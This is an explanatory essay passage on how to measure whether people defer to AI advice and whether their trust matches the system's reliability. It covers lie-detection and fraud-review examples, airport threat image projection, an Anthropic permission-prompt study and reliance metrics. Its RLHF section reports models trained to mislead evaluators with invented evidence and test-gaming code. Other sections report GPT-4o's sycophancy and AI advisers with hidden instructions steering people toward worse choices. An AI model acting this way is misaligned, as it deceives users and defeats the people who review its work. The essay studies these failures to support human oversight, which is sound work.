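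*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of people rejecting good advice. In this lie-detection study, 373 people rated ten written accounts, half of them deceptive, of events such as a car accident or an operation. Beside each account they saw a fictitious AI's verdict, and they gave their own rating on the same scale, from certainly a lie to certainly true. Some participants were told that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and the verdicts they saw were correct at the stated rate.

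When the AI's verdict was "deceptive", people moved an average of 19 points towards "truthful" on the 100-point scale. When it was "truthful", they moved only 5 points towards "deceptive". They also moved further from "deceptive" verdicts when the AI was more confident. The scale explains some of this, since an unsure person will always end up further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But it can't explain everything, because people did not move further from "truthful" verdicts when the AI was more confident. Loconte and colleagues point to people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies, their tendency to assume honesty, and the social cost of calling someone a liar.

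People advised by the accurate AI were worse at telling lies from true accounts than the AI would have been alone. Loconte and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen true account, where 0.5 is guessing. The AI scored 0.90 and the people it advised scored 0.76. People advised by the weak AI scored 0.57, so the accurate AI's advice clearly helped, but people failed to use a good part of it.

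The agreement ceiling explains why such raters are poor judges of a system. Suppose people can spot lies 55% of the time on their own. If they didn't defer to the detector, they would agree with an 89%-accurate detector on 54% of accounts and with a 54%-accurate detector on 50%. The agreement rates would differ by less than four points, even though the first detector is excellent and the second is nearly useless.

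These experiments do not support one typical value of d. People deferred a lot when they had to interpret a difficult image, and little when a plain sentence contradicted the advice or when following it meant accusing someone. So a company can't apply the deference rate from the mammography study, or from the school boards, to its own reviewers.

### Training a system to win approval

Developers also use people's approval to train systems, which can change the kind of mistakes those systems make.

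The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a language model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If a is the share of answers that are right, and people approve a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then:

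approval = at + (1 − a)f

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. Training could raise it to 72.5% by making about 81% of the answers right. It could also reach 72.5% with half of the answers still wrong, by making the wrong ones convincing enough that people approve 65% of them. Both models would earn the same reward. Which one the developer gets depends on which change is easier to learn, and when the question is hard and the rater is hurried, it may be easier to learn to give convincing answers than correct ones.

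Training can improve accuracy and still make the remaining errors harder to catch. If a system makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers and raters notice 170 of them, training that removes those 170 cuts the error rate from 20% to 3%. But raters will approve all 30 remaining errors. If training instead replaces the 170 with errors that raters don't notice, approval rises just as much and accuracy does not improve. In either case, the system's errors are no longer independent of the raters' errors, because the errors left after training are the ones that raters miss.

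*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers trained one small open model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, without being told which were which. For the stories, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could run the code. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. They tested two reward models on the stories, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers and one trained on judgements about this kind of question.

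| Task | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | Up 18.3 percentage points |

The answers barely became more correct. After training, the story model supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Evaluators had typically tried two or three simple tests per program. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, so the model wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

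Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the story model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input did not include the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

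They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy returned to near guessing, though it no longer fell during training as it had in their repeat of the original. The missing text accounted for most of the lost accuracy, but the other changes also had an effect.

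Chandna and colleagues retrained only the story model with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the tests on people. They found similar but milder cuts in the programming task, which left about three in ten problem descriptions incomplete. The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so the experiment is still a good demonstration of what can happen when nothing in the training distinguishes a true argument from a plausible one. It is poor evidence of how often this happens when developers give models the information they need.

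Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger, and note that it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

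The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion, and it released the update because of the users' response. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to win, so a good score was weak evidence that the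 model had improved. The testers' concerns turned out to be the better warning, and OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when user trials look good.

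## Testing whether raters are deferring

If a bank knows only that its staff agree with 91% of its fraud software's decisions, it can't tell how often they defer to the software. To find out, it has to change what the staff see. It can hide the software's answer from some of them, ask for their own answer before showing them the software's, plant known mistakes among the real decisions, or choose the advice at random.

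### Separating right decisions from wrong ones

All four designs are easier to understand if we split the agreement rate into two. In the simple model of deference, staff adopt the software's answer on a share d of payments and judge the rest themselves, with accuracy r. They therefore agree with right decisions at a rate of d + (1 − d)r, and with wrong decisions at a rate of d + (1 − d)(1 − r). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

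agreement with right decisions − agreement with wrong decisions = (1 − d)(2r − 1)

If staff defer on 70% of payments and judge the rest themselves with 85% accuracy, they agree with 95.5% of right decisions and 74.5% of wrong ones, a gap of 21 percentage points. The gap would be 70 points if they never deferred and zero if they always did.

A small gap doesn't prove that people are deferring, because people who are bad at the task also produce one. Staff who never deferred but were right only 60.5% of the time would also have a gap of 21 points, but they would agree with far fewer decisions (60.5% of the right ones and 39.5% of the wrong ones). In this model, d is the sum of the two rates minus 1, which is 0.955 + 0.745 − 1 = 0.70 for the first group and 0 for the second.

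This shortcut fails if the software tends to be wrong on payments that people also find hard. Suppose staff never defer, and are right on 90% of the payments that the software gets right but on only 40% of those it gets wrong. They will agree with 90% of the software's right decisions and 60% of its wrong ones, and the shortcut will estimate d as 0.50 when its true value is zero. The bank needs to know how staff would have judged the same payments without the software.

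### A control group that does not see the decision

The most direct test is to show the software's decisions to a random half of the staff and hide them from the other half. Both halves judge the same payments, and the bank counts how often each half's answers match the software's. With the original figures, the results would be as follows.

| Staff | Match when the software is right | Match when the software is wrong |
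|---|---|---|
| Did not see the software's answer | 85% | 15% |
| Saw the software's answer | 95.5% | 74.5% |

Showing people the wrong answers made them 59.5 percentage points more likely to give those answers. Since 15% would have made the same mistake anyway, only the other 85% could be influenced, so the estimate of d is 59.5 / 85, or 0.70. The same calculation for right decisions gives 10.5 / 15, also 0.70. In a real study the two estimates would probably differ, and the one for wrong decisions matters more for safety.

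A control group can show that following a system helps. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as phishing, or attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Analysts who used the product gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than a control group's, and they found up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute. Bono works for Microsoft. Also, not all of the gain came from following the product's verdicts, because it also reordered the queue. Analysts who see the most suspicious emails first will find more of them per minute even if they ignore the product's advice.

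*AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say "I don’t know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, either with access to an AI that the researchers had arranged to give wrong answers or in a control group without it. Everyone could decline to answer, but people with access to the AI almost never did. They were correct about a third as often as the control group, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones made them follow the AI less, though they still declined much less often than the control group. Because the advice was wrong by design, these experiments can't show whether an ordinary AI system would make people less accurate on average. They do show that both groups need an "I don't know" option, because without one the control group would have had to guess,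 and some of the effect would have disappeared.

Comparing staff with a control group shows only the average effect of seeing the software's answer. If seeing it makes ten people more likely to agree with it and ten others less likely, the two groups may look the same. The comparison also can't identify which staff deferred, or distinguish a clerk who accepted the answer without checking it from one who looked again and changed their mind for a good reason. If the software is wrong on only 1% of payments, a study of 500 payments will include about five wrong decisions, too few to conclude much from.

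### A judgement before and after

To measure how much an individual rater defers, a researcher can ask for a judgment on each case before and after showing the system's decision. The estimate is the share of initial disagreements in which the rater switches to the system's answer. The researcher should calculate it separately for the system's right and wrong decisions.

Suppose the bank's staff judge 1,000 payments this way, and the software is right about 800 of them. On their own, the staff would disagree with the software on 290 payments. They would be right on 170 of these, and the software would be right on the other 120. If they switch to the software's answer 70% of the time in both cases, they introduce 119 mistakes and correct 84, so their accuracy falls from 85% to 81.5%. Someone who saw only the 70% switching rate could not tell that the advice had made the staff less accurate.

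Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. Each of 233 people rated four options in everyday situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend, then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. Some advisers were neutral. Others were secretly instructed to promote an option that the researchers had designed to be worse, and some of those also used established influence tactics. The advisers with hidden instructions raised the odds of preferring a worse option by about five to eight times. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

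The neutral adviser was important to this design, since people sometimes change their answers just because someone asks them again. The bank could control for this by having some staff review each payment a second time without seeing the software's answer. If they still changed 5% of their answers, the bank shouldn't attribute all the switching in the other group to the software.

The bigger weakness is that asking for a first answer changes how people work. A clerk who has just marked a payment as genuine has studied it, and may not want to look inconsistent by changing the answer seconds later. If the screen shows "genuine" from the start, the clerk may never study the payment. A before-and-after study will therefore probably find less deference than there is in normal work, where people usually see the software's answer from the start. For the same reason, requiring a first answer may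 be a good safeguard even though it makes the measurement less realistic.

### Seeded errors and airport screening

Airports have long used planted errors to measure baggage screeners' attention. A screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb, so their employer can't use real bombs to test whether they would notice one. Threat image projection, or TIP, adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had projected one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the false item. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American version, in which every screener's responses were copied to a disk every three months so that the aviation regulator could judge the security teams.

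A screener's hit rate is the share of projected items that they detect. A single projection is weak evidence of a screener's skill, since the item may have been unusually easy or hard. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They found that about 100 projections per person gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in hit rates reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was luck. The airport aimed to project items into 2.9% of bags, so a screener would see 100 projections in about 3,400 bags.

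A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. Longer tests are more reliable, and the increase follows the standard Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data. By that formula, a test would need about 170 projections to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

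Screeners with higher TIP scores were also more likely to catch real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry such items through the checkpoint. Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert test results in one set of data and no correlation in another.

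One possible reason is that planted errors don't always look like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% to have a visible fault or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items projected onto loose things in a tray and 8% for items projected onto a bag. A screener could therefore get a good score partly by learning to recognise bad images. The same could happen in a hospital if the planted recommendations contained phrases that its triage software never uses.

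The frequency of planted errors also matters. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets find a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Airports show screeners fake threats partly to counteract this, because screeners who see guns every hour will keep looking for them. But a researcher who wants to know how well people do when errors are rare can't plant one in every ten cases. Planting one in every thousand would be more realistic and would take a hundred times as many cases to test the same number of errors.

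The timing of planted errors matters too. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It fell by only 2% at first, then faster. If a researcher plants all the errors at the start of a shift, the test will overstate how well raters catch errors over the whole shift.

Hit rates need to be read together with false alarm rates, which the airport's TIP system did not record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate, because people can find more targets just by saying "yes" more often. The bank's staff in the example would reject 25.5% of wrong decisions and 4.5% of right ones, which gives the same 21-point difference as before. A clerk who rejected 30% of payments at random would catch more planted errors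 than these staff, but would also reject 30% of the correct payments, so the difference would be zero.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a seeded-error study of the permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command.

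Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands, and the check blocked 937 (89%). The announcement gives enough figures to work out how often the two overlapped.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed permission from both the tester and the check, the testers would have stopped six commands that the check allowed, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Even as a second layer, human approval would have added very little protection in this setting.

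Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after at least 50 other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, which the decline in airport screeners' performance makes plausible, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Choosing the timing at random would have helped to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did so.

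The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. A developer whose company's database was at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, and this usually makes people more careful. Developers at work also see many more prompts than the testers did, over months instead of one session.

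Anthropic had an interest in its check doing well, and the commands were "clearly dangerous", the kind the check exists to block. The 89% result may not hold for subtler mistakes, such as a command that copies the right file to the wrong customer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on.

The most important figure Anthropic leaves out is the false alarm rate, which is how often the testers or the check rejected harmless commands in the experiment. A check that blocked 89% of all commands, harmless or not, would have got the same score and been unusable. The real check is clearly not that bad, since Gusto, which uses it, reports that only about 10% of its sessions include any block. But the study doesn't provide enough data to calculate the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate for either the testers or the check.

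Users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers had approved harmless commands at the same rate, and 86.4% of dangerous ones, their deference under the simple model would be 0.97 + 0.864 − 1, or about 83%. This is only a rough guess, because the two approval rates come from different people doing different work, and some of the commands that ordinary users rejected may have been dangerous.

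Users reject 39% of plans, a much higher rate than for single commands, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives this as a reason to let users approve a whole plan at the start, since they most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. Approving whole plans may well be better, but the 39% rate doesn't show that users catch dangerous ones. Many may reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design. Anthropic could test whether users catch dangerous plans by planting a dangerous step in some of them, as it did with the commands.

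### Advice chosen by a coin flip

Seeded errors work only when everyone can agree that a decision is wrong. For decisions with several reasonable answers, a researcher can assign the system's advice at random and see whether people's choices follow it. With two options, people who ignore the advice will match it half the time, whatever they prefer.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of this kind run at Anthropic. Fifty people with experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its farmers. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend expanding it to all farms or ending it.

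Each analyst faced four choices on the way to the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost
- which of two statistical methods to use for the comparison
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

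Each choice was between two defensible options. For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, adds that the agent was not allowed to falsify data and was supposed to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position.

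The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. In the simple model, people who defer on a share d of choices match a coin flip at a rate of (1 + d) / 2, so d is 2 × 0.86 − 1, or 0.72. Herdagdelen and colleagues got the same figure from a comparison in which analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

This measures influence, and it includes analysts who weighed the agent's argument and found it convincing. But the opposite argument would presumably have convinced them too if the coin had landed the other way. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and KIberblick reports that in 39% of the choices the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

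Some of the analysts had stated a view before the agent contradicted it, so their views can be compared before and after. They switched to the agent's side 60% of the time. They were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon their view when the agent disagreed with it than when the agent agreed. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, none of research experience, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

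A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured expanding or ending the service. Its effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Fifty recommendations are too few to distinguish a modest effect from none. The agent may also have affected the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices. The sides it favoured in those choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

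KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most interesting answer, and registering late offers less protection. The late registration matters little for an effect of 72 points, but it would matter more for a borderline result such as the one on the final recommendation.

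The trial's main limitation is that the agent was told to take a side. Without that instruction, it might present both options more evenly, and the analysts might then follow it less. But it would still favor certain options. Without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams used it, they could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Another limitation is that the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience in data analysis.

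Following the agent did not make the analyses bad. According to IT之家, 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and they took a median of 65 minutes rather than 90. The group without AI was small and not randomly assigned, so differences between the analysts may explain part of the gap. Even so, its size suggests the agent helped analysts write correct code. A company could reasonably want its analysts to use the agent while refusing to count their signatures as independent opinions.

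### Response times, reasons and self-reports

Companies often look for deference in the records they already have, such as how quickly people approve decisions. Response times are most useful for finding approvals that are too fast to be real reviews. Someone who approves a ten-line command in half a second has not read it. But a longer time doesn't show that they did, because they may have been doing something else. Fast work can also be good, as it was for the analysts who finished sooner with AI and made fewer serious mistakes.

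Written reasons are better evidence of independent judgment if they include something that the system's output did not. A nurse who overrules triage software because the patient sounded breathless has used her own information. Reasons that repeat the system's argument are harder to interpret. In the coin-flip trial, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. Their explanations would have looked competent to a manager and given no sign that a coin flip had settled most of the choices.

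Asking people whether they relied on the system is weaker still. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though they remembered most of their choices accurately. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent's views had been assigned, and that analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the rest. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

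People's opinions of the advice don't reveal much either. Nonalgorithmic reports that 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called its two misaligned advisers helpful with financial decisions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The lower scores suggest that some people noticed a problem, but a company with a 79% satisfaction rate would probably not suspect its product of steering customers towards worse choices.

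Self-reports are more believable when they count against the person making them. A reviewer who admits to approving prompts without reading them has little reason to make it up, whereas one who claims to have checked everything may be mistaken or protecting their job. Asking reviewers is therefore useful, but a company should test a claim such as "I made my own decision" with one of the four designs.

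Watching people work gives more detail than asking them afterwards. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. Twenty people are too few to estimate the rate of deference precisely, and thinking aloud may have made some of them more careful. The study is most useful for identifying what real checking looks like, so that a larger study can test for it.

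### The ethics of deceiving raters

A control group or a before-and-after survey can use a system's real decisions without deceiving anyone. Seeded errors and randomly assigned advice require deception, because people would behave differently if they knew which decisions were fake.

Researchers can reduce the deception by telling people that some cases are tests without revealing which ones. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP monitored them. Such a warning probably makes people more careful, so the test results would overstate how well they work without it. A researcher could measure this effect by warning only half of the raters, but would then have to justify leaving the others uninformed.

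A planted error must never take effect. In Anthropic's study, only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. A hospital would need a similar safeguard. If a nurse approves a planted recommendation to send home a man with chest pain, the software has to discard the approval and make sure the real recommendation reaches him without delay. Even then, reviewing fake cases takes the nurse's time away from patients, and a nurse who expects tests may dismiss a real mistake as one of them. Airports deal with the second problem by telling screeners at once when an item was projected and searching the bag when it was not.

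The consequences of a test for the rater should be limited too. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Such consequences are hard to defend when a score comes from 20 or 30 projections and is mostly luck. Anthropic's design, with one dangerous command per tester, can estimate how often testers as a group miss such commands, but it would be unfair to discipline anyone for a single miss. Employees also find it harder than paid volunteers to refuse a test, which is a reason to publish group results and keep individual ones out of performance reviews.

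Misleading advice can affect people after the study ends. Some participants in the experiment with misaligned advisers discussed weight-loss medication or low self-esteem, and may have been facing these problems themselves. As soon as such a study is over, researchers should tell participants which advice was deliberately bad and what the better option was. They should also explain that a hidden instruction produced the bad advice, so that participants don't conclude that they can never trust such a system.

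## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

Deferring to a good system can be reasonable, so a researcher who has measured deference still needs to know whether people rely on the system most where it is most reliable.

### Reported trust and actual reliance

The easiest approach is to ask people how much they trust the system. Many researchers use a 12-statement questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian and co-authors published in 2000. People rate statements such as "The system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system" from 1 to 7. The score measures people's attitude toward the system, not how much they rely on it.

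*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that people who had worked with more reliable automation gave it higher scores on Jian's trust questionnaire. People who were more inclined to trust automation beforehand also gave higher scores.

But trust scores are a poor guide to how much people rely on automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators a set of simulated flight tasks with optional automation. Scores on Jian's questionnaire did not predict how much the aviators used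 it, though 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate link. The type of task and the workload did predict use.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between people's trust in an AI and how often they followed its advice in a fact-checking task, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following. People can also follow a system they consider unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people rated one AI assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it on 61% of the final questions.

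### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a bank's staff judge 1,000 card payments alone, then see the software's answers and make their final decisions. The software is correct on 820 payments and the staff, working alone, are correct on 780. Both are right on 700 and both are wrong on 100. They disagree on the other 200, of which the software is right on 120 and the staff on 80. The staff switch to the software's answer in 60% of these disagreements, at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, and always keep their own answer when it matches the software's.

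| | Staff accept | Staff reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 772 | 48 | 820 |
| Software wrong | 148 | 32 | 180 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate is 92%. The staff accept 148 of the software's errors (82%), which is over-reliance, and reject 48 of its right answers (6%), which is under-reliance. Their final decisions are right for 804 payments (772 + 32), but they would have been right for 820 if they had accepted every answer from the software.

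These rates mix the software's influence with coincidence. The staff had already made the same mistake on 100 of the 148 payments, before they saw the software's answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. They calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

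relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

For the bank, RAIR is 72 / 120, or 60%, and RSR is 32 / 80, or 40%. Under-reliance is now 40% rather than 6%, because RAIR excludes the 700 payments that the staff and the software both got right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with advice outperform both the people alone and the system alone. The staff don't meet this standard, because their 80.4% accuracy with advice is above their own 78% but below the software's 82%.

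Neither ratio is enough by itself, because someone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100%. It is more informative to compare how often people switch to right advice (RAIR) with how often they switch to wrong advice (1 − RSR). For the bank, both figures are 60%, so the staff can't tell good advice from bad.

This comparison changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. They asked 199 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them an AI's advice after their first answer. For about half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Without highlights, RSR was 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they seem mostly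 to have kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. This is unsurprising, as they were right only about 55% of the time on their own. People who reported more trust in the AI had a slightly higher RAIR and a slightly lower RSR, which is what more trust without better judgement would produce.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the accuracy people lose by following a system too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by following it in the wrong cases. To measure each loss, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's first answer and the system's.

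Suppose the bank's software also labels each answer as high or low confidence. Across the 200 disagreements, it is right in 90 of the 100 high-confidence cases and 30 of the 100 low-confidence cases. The ideal decision-maker follows the software when its confidence is high and otherwise keeps the staff's answers, which gives 700 + 90 + 70 = 860 right decisions, or 86%. The software alone is right 82% of the time, which is better than the staff alone, so combining the two could add at most four percentage points.

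The ideal decision-maker follows the software in 50% of disagreements. The staff follow it in 60%, so by Guo and colleagues' definition they over-rely on it. To measure how much this reduces accuracy, we can make the ideal decision-maker follow the software in 60% of disagreements too. It would then accept all 100 high-confidence answers and 20 of the low-confidence ones, and would judge 852 payments correctly.

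reliance loss = 86.0% − 85.2% = 0.8 points

discrimination loss = 85.2% − 80.4% = 4.8 points

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the four points available, which gives 0.2 and 1.2. Nearly all the loss comes from following the software in the wrong cases, so telling the staff to be more sceptical would not help. If the staff followed it in 50% of disagreements but still ignored its confidence, their accuracy would fall slightly, from 80.4% to 80%.

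Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. The exact size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because most questions are unique, so nobody can observe how often the AI would be right on others just like them. The main analysis uses a generous estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, which makes people look worse, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

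### Plotting acceptance against accuracy

Suppose two other teams judge the same payments, give the same first answers, and also follow the software in 120 of the 200 disagreements, so both have an agreement rate of 92%. The day team follows all 100 high-confidence answers and 20 of the low-confidence ones. The night team follows all 100 low-confidence answers and 20 of the high-confidence ones. Confident accusations of fraud may put the night team off, as confident accusations of lying did to participants in Loconte and colleagues' experiment. The day team's final decisions are right 85.2% of the time and the night team's 75.6%.

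A calibration curve shows the difference. The bank first sorts the software's decisions into bands by their stated confidence. For each band, it calculates the share of decisions that were right and the share that people accepted, then plots accuracy on the horizontal axis and acceptance on the vertical axis. It should plot measured accuracy instead of stated confidence, because stated confidence can be too high. A real study might use five or ten bands, but two are enough for this example.

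| | Low confidence (400 payments) | High confidence (600 payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 62.5% | 95% |
| Day team accepts | 80% | 100% |
| Night team accepts | 100% | 87% |
| Original staff accept | 90% | 93% |

The day team's line rises because they accept more where the software is more reliable. The night team's line falls, so their trust moves in the wrong direction. The original staff's line rises slightly, but this doesn't show that they used the confidence information, because their own first answers matched the software's more often when its confidence was high. Plotting only the cases where the first answer differed from the software's removes this effect. The original staff then accept 60% in both bands, while the day team goes from 20% to 100% and the night team from 100% to 20%.

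People can be on the diagonal, accepting 95% of the answers in a band that is 95% right, without being able to tell which answers are wrong. Someone who rejected 5% of the answers at random would be on it, and nearly all of the answers they rejected would be right. In that case, people should accept every answer in the band, unless their own judgement there is more accurate than the system's. The bank should therefore also plot acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. This takes a lot of data, because even 600 high-confidence payments include only 30 errors.

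### What the parole study's agreement rate leaves out

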